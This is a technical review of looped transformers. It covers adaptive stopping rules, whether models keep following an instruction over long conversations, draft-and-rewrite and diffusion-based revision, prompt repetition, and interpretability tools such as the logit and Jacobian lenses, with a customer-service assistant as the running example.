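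In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) argue that training a gate together with the model can harm the model. The gate's probabilities determine how strongly training corrects each pass, so they affect which passes learn to give good answers. They trained small models on arithmetic expressions, either with a gate or with fixed weights that emphasized the early passes. The fixed-weight model, stopping when its top answer had a large enough lead, needed 1.4 passes on average to reach 95% accuracy. Models trained with two kinds of gate needed 2.8 and 3.6. Fitting a new gate to a frozen fixed-weight model worked well, but fitting one to a frozen gate-trained model brought no improvement, so the weakness was in the states that joint training had produced.

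On Ouro, Popescu and colleagues could change only the stopping rule. They compared the gate with the best simple rule in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The simple rules stop when the model's confidence is high enough or when its state or prediction has nearly stopped changing. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, used fewer passes in seven, and had both advantages in three. Many of the differences were small, and the results come from single runs.

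The best method for deciding when to stop can depend on how developers set the threshold. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) compared the gate in Ouro-1.4B with a small trained classifier on 8,517 held-out questions. When the threshold only had to keep the measured accuracy loss on development data within one percentage point, the gate saved more computation, by 2.2% of the four-pass total. When the upper end of the uncertainty range for that loss also had to stay within one point, the classifier saved 5.3% more. The classifier showed no clear advantage over an untrained rule based on how much answer probabilities changed between passes. On an unfamiliar test of social common sense, stopping early with the classifier lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while the gate stayed within the one-point limit.

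Le and colleagues point out that neither confidence nor a stable state guarantees a correct prediction. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two models answered 79.5% of questions correctly when they used all their passes. When the rule let them stop at 50% confidence, they stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 passes, and their accuracy fell to 4% and 1%. With a similar rule, the customer-service assistant could become confident in opening with "Hello" and stop before a later pass applied the instruction to write in French.

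As with the looped version of Gemma, early predictions are more usable if the training loss included them. In *One Model, Two Paths* (Shen, Zhao and Li, 2026), training only the looped output of a small retrofit raised its single-pass perplexity by about 19% compared with ordinary continued training. Giving the single-pass output 5% of the weight in the loss cut the increase to about 4%, and the looped output kept two thirds of its gain.

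### Whether shorter runs give the same answers

One part of answer stability is whether a model gives the same answer when its run is shortened. Zhao and Tang tested this with four looped models on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, using each model's three-pass answers as the reference. Their shortcut, which replaces the middle pass with a prediction of its result, gave the same answer as the full run on 47.9% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and the subject. Stopping after two passes matched the full run on 47.2% to 99.3%.

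Agreement varied even more when the models predicted the next word of a text. The research version of Inkling 2 Mini chose the same word with two passes as with three in 91.0% of cases, but ARLoop, a much smaller model, did so in only 16.0%. The early settling that Olszowiec and colleagues found therefore does not occur in all looped models.

The shortcut can give better answers even when it often disagrees with the full run. The 47.9% agreement was for LoopRes on school mathematics, where the shortcut got 50.0% of the questions right and the full run got 33.3%. Zhao and Tang had tuned the shortcut on correct answers to 72 practice questions, which may explain much of that gain.

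Accuracy can also stay similar while many answers change. On the 144 mathematics questions, Inkling 2 Mini's research version got only four more right with three passes than with two, yet 39 of its answers changed. An instruction-following test that reported only the average for each number of passes would miss most of those changes, so researchers should also count how many replies each extra pass corrects and how many it makes wrong.

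## Keeping an instruction in force over a long conversation

In a long conversation, a model may have to follow an instruction it received many turns earlier. For example, the first line of the prompt might ban the company's name, and forty turns later a customer might ask who made the phone. Looping gives the model more computation before each token of its reply, but usually no memory that lasts from one token to the next. It might still help the model find and apply the old instruction, as results on long prompts suggest. But no one appears to have tested whether looped models keep following an instruction for longer than single-pass models.

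### A fresh start at every token

A looped model starts each new token from the conversation's text and its cached keys and values, not from the hidden state in which the previous token's loop ended. For each token of turn 41, attention therefore has to find an earlier instruction such as "never name the company" again, just as in a single-pass model. Input injection doesn't change this, because it repeats only the encoding at the current position.

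The term "persistent state" obscures the difference. *StateLoop* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a state added to a looped transformer, with a trained gate that controls how much of the state to keep after each pass. Adding the state lowered perplexity, but each token has its own state, which persists only from one pass to the next.

Starting again is less of a handicap than it may seem. Mozer and colleagues distinguish looking up the past from carrying forward a summary that each new input updates. Their example is the latch problem, a 1990s test in which a network had to retain one bit from early in a sequence until much later. This was hard for recurrent networks but is trivial for a transformer, which can look the bit up. The instruction "Never name the company" is similar, since the rule stays the same and remains in the text.

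But the lookup gets harder as the conversation grows, because more tokens share the attention. Attention gives each token a weight proportional to eˢ, where s measures how well the token's key matches the current query. Suppose one token represents the ban and its s is 6 higher than every other token's. Since e⁶ is about 403, the ban gets 403/1,403, or 29%, of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens. With 20,000 others, it gets 2%. Real attention heads can learn to widen the gap in s, but what they learn has to work in every conversation.

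### Why more passes could help

Several rounds of attention could offset this dilution. On the first pass, the current position picks up a little information about the ban. On the second, its query includes that information and can match the ban's key more closely. If the ban's advantage rises from 6 to 10, its share of attention among 20,000 other tokens rises from 2% to 52%. Another pass could connect the rule to the request by working out that "Who made this phone?" asks for the forbidden name. A further pass could resolve a conflict, such as a customer's claim that the company has lifted the ban.

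Additional layers could do the same, so this argument supports depth in general, not looping specifically. More rounds can also strengthen the wrong match. If the customer's claim fits the query better than the ban does, the second pass may concentrate attention on the claim.

The most direct evidence on long prompts comes from Thinking Machines, which found that the research version of Inkling 2 Mini did better on GraphWalks and MRCR v2 when it ran more passes. GraphWalks, the path-finding test, requires several rounds of lookups, each depending on the one before. In MRCR v2, the user makes the same request several times during a long conversation, for example for a poem about a particular animal, and the last message asks the model to reproduce a specific response, such as the third poem.

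MRCR v2 resembles a long customer-service conversation more than GraphWalks does, but in both tests the final message tells the model what to look for. A customer who asks who made the phone doesn't mention any rule, so the model has to recall the ban unprompted. Both tests also score only one answer, while the model has to obey the ban in every reply. The gains show that extra passes can help a model use distant text, which is necessary but not sufficient for keeping an instruction in force.

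*Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (2026) compares repetition with depth more directly. It tests a transformer that repeats the attention step within a layer against a deeper transformer with matched compute. Both models had to retrieve one fact from a document of up to 8,000 tokens full of distracting sentences. As the document grew, the repeating model's recall declined more slowly, and it led by 7.2 percentage points in the hardest setting. Here too, the question indicated which fact to find.

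Extra passes can stop helping. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, models trained with a fixed number of passes solved chains of up to 15 lookups after seven passes, and three more passes did not let them solve longer chains. Models trained with varying numbers of passes solved chains of up to 24 or 25 lookups. These lookups retrieved facts from the weights, so the limits may differ for instructions in a prompt.

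### How ordinary models lose instructions

Small models can stop following instructions within a few turns. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a single-pass model, on 240 scripted conversations of up to eight turns. The user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, and a program checked every reply. The model satisfied 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Later turns could have three rules in force instead of one or two, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole decline.

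Most newer models follow a standing instruction more steadily. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one lasting rule, then asked related questions without repeating it. On average, 90.9% of replies at turn 3 both answered the question and kept the rule, compared with 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%. Each model's score at a given turn is based on about 25 replies, so small changes mean little. In a longer test of the six models other than Gemini, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

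Zhu and Yuan also examined why the models failed. Whenever a reply broke the rule, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule instead. The model could do so in 70 of 79 cases (88.6%). They conclude that the models usually remember the rule but fail to apply it.

This finding makes MRCR v2 a weaker measure of persistence, because models mostly keep the ability to retrieve something on request. It also seems to favor looping, since extra passes might help a model connect a rule to its reply. But asking a model to state the rule makes the lookup easier, so a correct answer doesn't show that attention found the rule while the model was writing the reply that broke it. Some failures come from counting. A model could remember "exactly three sentences" and still write four. At turn 50, the models could state every numerical rule but obeyed only 79.2% of them,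 and all five failures involved counting within the reply.

Varshney and Yadav found a similar gap between stating the rules and following them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to list the current and withdrawn rules before answering. On familiar types of rule, its list was exactly right in 92% of turns. Yet on a test set that included unfamiliar types, the rate at which it followed withdrawn rules rose from 13.0% to 24.6%. Further training that contrasted these replies with correct ones cut the rate to 9.4%. The architecture stayed the same, so at least some of these failures come from training rather than from too few passes.

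*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than forty turns later, asks for ten easy flowers. The model should leave out lilies and other flowers that are toxic to cats. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. The researchers chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so models probably fail less often in ordinary conversations.

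Five of the models ran both with and without written reasoning, which gives indirect evidence on whether extra computation helps. Each score below is the weighted percentage of requirements the model met.

| Model | Early detail, no reasoning | Early detail, with reasoning | Holding back, no reasoning | Holding back, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 36.4 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
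| Kimi K2.5 | 29.3 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28.7 | 41.8 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| Hy3 preview | 25.2 | 43.8 | 52.7 | 51.3 |

Reasoning raised scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that depended on an early detail, such as the cat. It made almost no difference on tasks where the user set conditions for an action and later asked for the action before the conditions were met. The ban on the company's name resembles the second kind of task, because the assistant has to withhold something that a customer directly requests.

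Extra passes might not produce the same pattern. A model that reasons in writing can copy the early detail into the text just before its answer, where it is easier to attend to, but a looped model's passes don't add such a copy to the text.

None of these studies included a model known to be looped. Researchers could give the research version of Inkling 2 Mini a rule once, then measure adherence at turns 1, 10 and 40 with one to five passes. The conversation before each test should be identical for every number of passes, because one slip puts the company's name into the text, which may make another more likely. If extra passes help the model keep following the rule, their advantage should grow as the conversation gets longer. A constant advantage would mean only that they improve adherence in general.

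### Carrying a state from token to token

In an ordinary transformer, each layer can attend only to what the same layer cached for earlier tokens. A few designs also pass a hidden state from one token to the next. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) feeds a chosen layer's state at one token into other layers at the next. *T²MLR* (2026) takes the state from a middle layer and uses a gate to blend it into an earlier middle layer at the next token.

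A team from Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, used the state after the last layer:

h(t) = F(x(t), h(t − 1), C)

Here x(t) is the current token, h(t − 1) is the previous token's final state, C is the cache, and F is the whole stack of layers. The researchers also inserted a "thought token" after each real one, an extra position at which the same layers refine the state before the model predicts the next word. The computation for that word then builds on the refined state.

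In a 16-layer model, this design gave a prediction error of 0.783 bits per byte of text. Removing the link between tokens but keeping the thought tokens raised the error to 0.792, so the link helped. With equal training compute, the design did slightly worse than a two-pass looped model at the smallest budget (0.783 against 0.777) and better at the largest (0.718 against 0.729). The team tested only two small model sizes, mainly on text prediction, and acknowledge that they don't know whether the results extend to larger models or to tasks such as reasoning.

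Their training method also gives the model little practice at carrying an instruction over a long distance. Processing tokens in order would be slow, so training processes the whole text in parallel, then repeats this one to four times. Each time, every position receives the state its neighbor had in the previous round. During training, information can therefore travel at most four positions through the link alone. Anything from further back has to come through attention, as in an ordinary transformer.

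Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, proposes a design that would train the link over the entire text. An encoder first builds keys and values for the text. A decoder then goes through it one token at a time:

s(t) = D(merge(e(t), s(t − 1)), M, C)

The decoder combines each token's encoding with the state left by the previous token. It can also attend to the encoder's memory of the text so far and to a cache of its own recent keys and values. The state carries over from the prompt into the reply. If the encoder and decoder had 48 layers each, each token would use only 96 layer applications, but the path through the state would contain 480,000 after 10,000 tokens. Zhang states that gains in reasoning and hardware efficiency "remain to be established".

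Even with such a link, the model would have to learn to preserve an instruction through thousands of updates. If each token kept 99.9% of the ban's trace in the state, only about 0.005% would remain after 10,000 tokens, compared with about 37% if each token kept 99.99%. The model could still look up the ban through attention, but then the carried state would add little.

Keeping an instruction's influence in the hidden state doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it either. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers the hidden state toward a requested property at every token, so the model doesn't have to retrieve or remember the request. In ten-turn conversations, the effect of steering lasted longer than that of an instruction given once, but it was still weaker than when the same requests were asked separately.

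A company can also repeat the instruction at each turn, which works with any model. Zhu and Yuan found that adding the rule to the input again recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But the reminder has to be kept up to date, because when a user had changed a rule and the reminder still contained the old version, the models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases.

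## Revising written text instead of hidden states

A looped model's extra passes can change a word only before the model writes it. Suppose the customer-service assistant must reply in exactly three French sentences but begins a fourth. No later pass can remove the words it has already written. A system that revises its written text can still cut a sentence, if it notices that there are too many.

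Three techniques repeat work on text instead of hidden states, and none of them needs a looped network. A model can rewrite its own draft, a diffusion language model can fill in and revise a whole passage over many steps, and a user can give an ordinary model the prompt twice.

### Draft, critique and rewrite

In Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, the same model writes a reply, criticizes it and rewrites it, without further training. To criticize the draft, the model receives it along with the instructions and lists the problems, for instance that the draft has four sentences and names the company. The model then receives the draft and the criticism and writes a new version. The cycle can repeat until the model finds nothing more to fix.

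If the draft and the rewrite take 60 tokens each and the critique takes 80, the model generates 200 tokens instead of 60. The customer also waits longer, because the company can't show a draft that may still change.

Checking and revising their own output helps some recent models more than others. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. In one experiment, three models had to check and revise their own output. The share of replies that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Claude had room to improve, since it met every constraint on only 49.6% of prompts in the main test. DeepSeek's gain may partly come from having more space to finish its answer, because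 raising its output limit alone increased the number of constraints at which its success rate fell below half from three to five.

A reviser has more to repair with the sentence limit than with the ban on the company's name. In Vasileva's main test, the models always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but averaged 54% across prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% on average across prompts with 1 to 12.

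Noticing the error is the harder part of revision. Vasileva also had three models write five separate drafts for each prompt and counted a success if any draft met every constraint. This raised success by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas gains of 51 to 54 points would have been possible if the drafts had failed independently. Nearly all the drafts differed, yet the models kept failing on the same prompts. A model that repeats a mistake in every draft may well also miss it when critiquing its own work.

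Models behave similarly on harder tasks outside instruction following. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), models could submit several answers to the same problem. Without feedback, 94.2% of runs on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath ended because the model repeated an answer. With feedback on whether each answer was right, 64.7% of runs ended with a correct one. A program can easily provide such feedback for some constraints, such as a limit on the number of sentences, by counting them and reporting the number to the model.

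A rewrite can also break a constraint that the draft satisfied. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* that draft-and-fix methods often do this because they ignore how constraints affect one another. Their alternative adds instructions that link the constraints before the model writes. For a text that must be comprehensive but under 200 words, it might add an instruction to put key details in bullet points. They report 39% fewer violations than with the plain prompt. However, the method generates 11 trial outputs to estimate which constraints conflict, so it also takes substantial compute.

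### When written reasoning lowers adherence

Chain of thought lets a model plan and check its reply before giving it, but it can make the model worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering. Scores on IFEval fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% of constraints satisfied to 59.0%. Every model also did worse on ComplexBench, where some constraints depend on others.

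Reasoning sometimes helped, mainly with formats such as valid JSON and with unusual requirements such as using a rare letter six times. It hurt when models focused on the content and neglected a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule. Models sometimes inserted English into a reply that had to be entirely in another language, as the customer-service assistant would if it added an English translation to its French reply.

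Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the instructions. They measured average attention to the words of each constraint as the models wrote the answer, and found that it was usually lower after reasoning. Some of that drop is unavoidable because reasoning adds tokens that share the attention. Stronger evidence comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which the drop was larger where reasoning had made the answer worse. This correlation doesn't show that lost attention caused the failures.

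The average drop in instruction following is smaller in some newer models. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched reasoning on and off while keeping the weights and prompts the same. With reasoning on, the share of IFEval prompts whose constraints were all met fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in five Qwen3 models. It rose by up to 3.3 points in three of four Hunyuan models and stayed the same in the fourth.

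These averages combine many gains and losses, much like those that extra passes cause in a looped model. In Qwen3-14B, reasoning fixed replies to 4.8% of prompts and spoiled replies to 5.4%. Across the Qwen3 models, it raised success by 5.3 points on constraints that involve counting or planning the whole reply, and lowered it by 8.5 points on those requiring an exact local form, such as a ban on commas. Reasoning might therefore help a model write exactly three sentences but make it more likely to break a rule that a single wrong token can violate.

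Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, which alone would create some contrast between them. But the same groups showed the same contrast in all four Hunyuan models. Much of the loss on exact form came from changes in answer length. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about two points.

Li and colleagues tested four remedies:

- adding examples of corrected reasoning to the prompt;
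- having the model reflect on its reasoning and answer, then revise them;
- letting the model decide whether to reason;
- training a separate classifier to decide whether the model should reason.

Compared with reasoning alone, reflection raised IFEval scores in 11 of 14 models but lowered ComplexBench scores in 10. Reflection also required a second generation for every prompt. The classifier gave the most consistent gains, but each model needed a separate one.

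The remedies look weaker when compared with a direct answer without reasoning. Among the 13 models with published IFEval scores, reflection beat the direct answer in seven. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 63.6% to 74.3% but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's from 49.0% to 34.9%. The classifier beat the direct answer in only three models, although its scores come from half of the prompts.

### Diffusion language models

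A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and predicts a token for every blank at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, then uses them to predict the remaining blanks again. An early word can therefore depend on a later one. In the basic design, a filled position never changes, so the model, like a left-to-right model, can't revise a word it has already chosen. Some versions allow revision, either by turning doubtful tokens back into masks or by replacing them directly.

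LLaDA2.1, from the Chinese company Ant Group, replaces tokens directly. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule with two confidence thresholds. The model fills a mask when its top candidate's probability exceeds the first threshold. It replaces an existing token when a different token becomes the top candidate with a probability above the second. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.9. The model fills the first position with "Bonjour" at a probability of 0.8. If a later position contains the company's name and "nous" becomes the top candidate, the model replaces the name at a probability of 0.95 but keeps it at 0.85.

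Cutting the fourth sentence is harder because each edit replaces one token with another at the same position. Removing the sentence takes many coordinated edits, while joining it to the third sentence may take only a few. The model also works through the text in blocks, though an optional mode lets it return to earlier blocks.

The table gives the share of IFEval prompts on which the larger LLaDA models and two left-to-right models met every constraint.

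| Model | Method | IFEval | Tokens per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Left to right | 83.73% | 1 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | Left to right | 81.15% | 1 |
| LLaDA2.0-flash | Diffusion, no editing | 82.62% | 1.47 |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, quality mode | Diffusion with editing | 83.55% | 1.41 |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, speed mode | Diffusion with editing | 83.36% | 2.24 |

The diffusion models follow instructions about as well as the left-to-right models. LLaDA2.1's lead over its predecessor is about five of IFEval's 541 prompts, and its developers also added reinforcement learning, so editing may not explain even this small lead. Diffusion also saves less time on instructions than on code. In quality mode, LLaDA2.1 produces 9.18 tokens per forward pass on the coding test HumanEval+ but 1.41 on IFEval.

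An editor can fix only the errors it detects. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) points out that LLaDA2.1's editor was trained on random wrong tokens, but in use it has to correct the model's own fluent mistakes. A random word in a French sentence is easier to detect than a well-written fourth sentence that breaks a three-sentence limit. Training a smaller LLaDA2.1 model on its own errors generally improved its accuracy with fewer edits. It also reduced needless corrections before short factual answers.

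Training can matter more than the way a model generates text. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) takes the weight changes from instruction tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, and adds them to Dream-7B, a diffusion model that other developers had built from the same base. Dream's IFEval score rose from 63.0% to as much as 77.1%, with no extra computation when generating text. The researchers used IFEval to choose how strongly to mix the weights, so the best score is somewhat inflated.

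Diffusion models can also write around text that is already in place. A company could specify the last sentence of a reply and have the model write the two sentences before it. *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark for such tasks, in which left-to-right models get only a description of the required text and its position.

### Looping inside a diffusion model

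*Looped Diffusion Language Models* combines the two kinds of repetition. Its model, LoopMDM, fills in masked tokens over many steps and also repeats some of its layers within each step.

The researchers compared layouts of a 12-layer model with 170 million parameters, using the same total training compute for each. Looping the second and third layers worked best, lowering the loss from 3.798 to 3.729. Looping the last two lowered it only to 3.777. Looping more than six layers was worse than not looping, and looping all 12 raised the loss to 3.933.

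The looped model trained with a random number of passes from 1 to 12, averaging 6.5. Each training step therefore ran about 12 + 5.5 × 2 = 23 layers on average instead of 12, so the looped model trained for about half as many steps as the ordinary one. It still matched the ordinary model's final loss with 2.3 to 3.3 times less training compute, depending on the text collection.

Smaller models trained on mathematics problems also benefited. With 16 passes, a 14-layer LoopMDM scored up to 8.5 points higher on GSM8K than an ordinary 14-layer diffusion model. With eight passes, it beat a 21-layer model by 2.7 points. The two models used about the same amount of computation per training step, but LoopMDM with eight passes runs 28 layers per step when generating text, and this extra computation may explain part of its lead.

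A sudoku experiment shows how the two kinds of repetition work together. The researchers made a one-layer model fill in the cells from left to right, so it couldn't start with the easy ones. On one puzzle, its predictions contained 24 errors after one pass, 7 after two and none after three. The loop had corrected the planned solution before the model committed to any cell. An assistant built this way could, in principle, detect that its planned reply is four sentences long before committing to the first word. An ordinary looped model has no blank positions for working out the rest of the reply.

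Extra passes helped most midway through the filling-in process, when the model had some context but many blanks left. Stopping the loop once the state had almost settled cut the average number of passes from 12 to about five and barely changed benchmark accuracy. The experiments covered text prediction, common benchmarks, mathematics and sudoku, but not instruction following.

### Giving the model the prompt twice

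Tokens in a left-to-right model attend only to earlier tokens, so if a customer's question comes before the company's rules, the model encodes the question without access to the rules. When the prompt appears twice, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Repeating the prompt may help the assistant connect "Who made this phone?" with the ban on the company's name, but it can't remove a fourth sentence from the reply.

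*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven commercial models without written reasoning. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened them in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gains came from the repeated words. Although repetition doubles the input, response times barely changed, except for very long prompts to Claude models, because models process input tokens in parallel.

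Written reasoning removes most of the benefit of repeating the prompt. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning often starts by restating the prompt. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 3.1 points from repetition when answering directly and 0.7 when it could reason first. The benefit also depends on what the user repeats. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets.

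These tests scored whether answers were correct rather than whether models followed instructions. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) measured adherence by asking seven models to answer 300 medical questions using an eight-step procedure. With one copy of the procedure in the prompt, 90.2% of responses passed all eight checks. With two copies, 93.2% did, and a third copy added almost nothing. Accuracy was 60.2% with either one copy or two.

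With the second copy, however, models chose an answer before the third step more often (2.3%, up from 1.5%), although the procedure told them not to. In a blind comparison of 30 apparent improvements, a human judge preferred the response to the doubled instruction in 10 cases and saw no difference in 20. Small gains like these matter most when software has to find each step in the response.

A reminder at the end of the prompt may help more when another task comes between the instruction and the reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models followed IFEval constraints less often when the prompt also contained another task. Compliance stayed between 90% and 100% when the prompt highlighted the constraint and ended with a reminder. The experiment tested both changes together, so the reminder's separate effect is unknown.

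### Written and hidden refinement compared

| Method | Can it undo an error? | Does the constraint return at each step? | Can a person read the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry loop | Only before writing the token | No, though attention can still reach it | No |
| Re-read loop | Only before writing the token | Yes, as part of the encoded prompt | No |
| Draft, critique and rewrite | Yes, anywhere in the draft | Yes, if each request includes it | Yes |
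| Diffusion with editing | Yes, if confident enough in a replacement | Yes, the prompt stays in view | Yes, as unfinished text |
| Prompt given twice | No | Once more, before writing starts | There are none |

Hidden passes suit errors that the model can prevent at a single token, such as starting with "Hello" instead of "Bonjour" when the user asked for French. If an error appears only once the text exists, such as a fourth sentence when the user asked for three, rewriting is more suitable. A developer can use both, since a looped model can also rewrite its drafts.

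A critique can also check directly whether the draft has three sentences, whereas a re-read loop only supplies the instruction again. The difference could matter, because Zhu and Yuan found that models could usually state a rule they had just broken.

A readable critique may not show why the model changed its answer. The draft is still useful because a company can count its sentences automatically and reject a reply with four sentences before the customer sees it.

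## What repetition does to interpretability

A company can check a written draft before the customer sees it, but a looped model's hidden passes produce only numbers. Suppose the customer-service assistant has been told not to reveal the company's name, but does so after forty turns. Its developers would want to know where the hidden states represented the instruction and which step failed. Attention may never have retrieved the instruction, or the model may have retrieved it on one pass and lost it on the next. Interpretability research tries to answer such questions by examining a model's internal computation.

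Looping gives researchers more hidden states to examine without adding weights. Ouro-1.4B stores 24 sets of layer weights and runs them four times, so each token passes through 96 layers. A 60-token reply produces 5,760 hidden states, compared with 1,440 in an ordinary 24-layer model. An ordinary 96-layer model would produce as many states as Ouro, but with four times as many sets of weights. Ouro should be easier to understand than that model if each layer does the same job on every pass, because researchers would then have 24 jobs to work out instead of as many as 96.

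### Looking for hidden steps

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's output step directly. This ranks the possible next tokens as if the model had stopped there. In the French assistant, "Hello" might rank first after layer 10 and "Bonjour" after layer 20. But the output step is normally trained only on the last layer's states, so it may produce nonsense from earlier ones. Huginn has two more layers after its loop, and a variant of the logit lens called the coda lens sends the state through those layers before decoding it.

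In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both lenses to look for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn. They gave the model arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and told it to answer without showing its work. If it computed 6 first and then 7, "6" should have climbed the ranking before "7". The researchers tracked both tokens on 67 problems that the model answered correctly. Both climbed quickly in the first few passes, with the final answer generally ahead. Around the sixth pass, the two changed places on most problems. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been re-evaluating its answer, but did not investigate this.

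The two lenses also gave conflicting results. After the loop's fourth layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer". A researcher using only one lens could have concluded that the numbers disappear and return on every pass.

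Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought but did not rule one out. There may have been little to find, since Huginn answered only 19% of the arithmetic problems correctly. Its accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32. With written reasoning and 64 passes, it reached 24.9%. A short project on the blog of BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, reports that answers decoded from Huginn change from wrong to right over successive passes. The analysis was qualitative, and the change could come from gradually improving one answer as easily as from reasoning in steps.

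Hidden steps are easier to find in small models trained on tasks that require them. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes models that follow a chain of links, including one with four layers that run eight times. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a hidden state. On chains of four links, the first link's result became readable after the second pass, the second link's after the third, and both the third link's result and the final answer after the fourth. The same probes did no better than chance on an untrained model. On chains of eight links, intermediate results stayed readable for only about two passes on average, so a researcher who examined only the last state would miss most of them.

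### The Jacobian lens

Where the logit lens ignores the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens estimates what they will do to a state. Researchers measure how a small change in the state at one layer, the source, affects the state at a later layer, the target. They then average this effect over many texts:

J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h(source)

Multiplying a state by J estimates what it will contribute at the target, where the output step can decode it. Suppose each state is a single number. If raising the source by 0.1 raises the target by about 0.2 on every text, J is 2 and the estimate is good. If the same change raises the target by 0.2 on half the texts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the effects cancel, so J is zero and the lens shows nothing even though the source affects the target on every text.

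In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro-2.6B, Huginn with 16 passes, and the single-pass model Qwen3.6-27B. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer and averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

The lens failed between passes in Ouro. In a prompt about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the lens carried the concept "Italy" across 39 layers in Qwen and from the middle of an Ouro pass to its end. It did not carry the concept from Ouro's second pass to its third, although both passes represented it. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which scored the prediction after every pass, so each pass has to put its results into a form the output step can read and the next pass has to convert them back.

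Fitting a separate lens for each pass solved the problem. On the first pass, the lens showed only words related to boots and shoes. "Italy" appeared on the second pass and remained on the third and fourth. For the prompt 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second pass, but the full answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth. These are single prompts, but they show the kind of sequence that Lu and colleagues looked for in Huginn.

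In Huginn, a lens works only when the pass it reads is within about two passes of the pass it targets. When asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the model had "Tokyo" in its state by the second or third pass. Four lenses, aimed at passes 4, 8, 12 and 16, each showed "Tokyo" shortly before the target pass. The answer was present throughout, but a researcher using only the last lens would have thought it appeared near the end. The lenses for passes 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so researchers can fit a lens once and reuse it on other passes.

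The answer stays readable in Huginn, but the loop does not store it. Wang and Reid cut off the injected prompt from the eighth pass onward. Before the cut, the answer's median rank among all tokens was 11. It fell to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, which is close to chance. In another test, they replaced the injected prompt with one that differed by a single word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the replacement came at the twelfth of 16 passes. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its answer from the injected prompt, so a researcher looking for an instruction such as "reply in French" should examine the encoded prompt as well as the loop's state.

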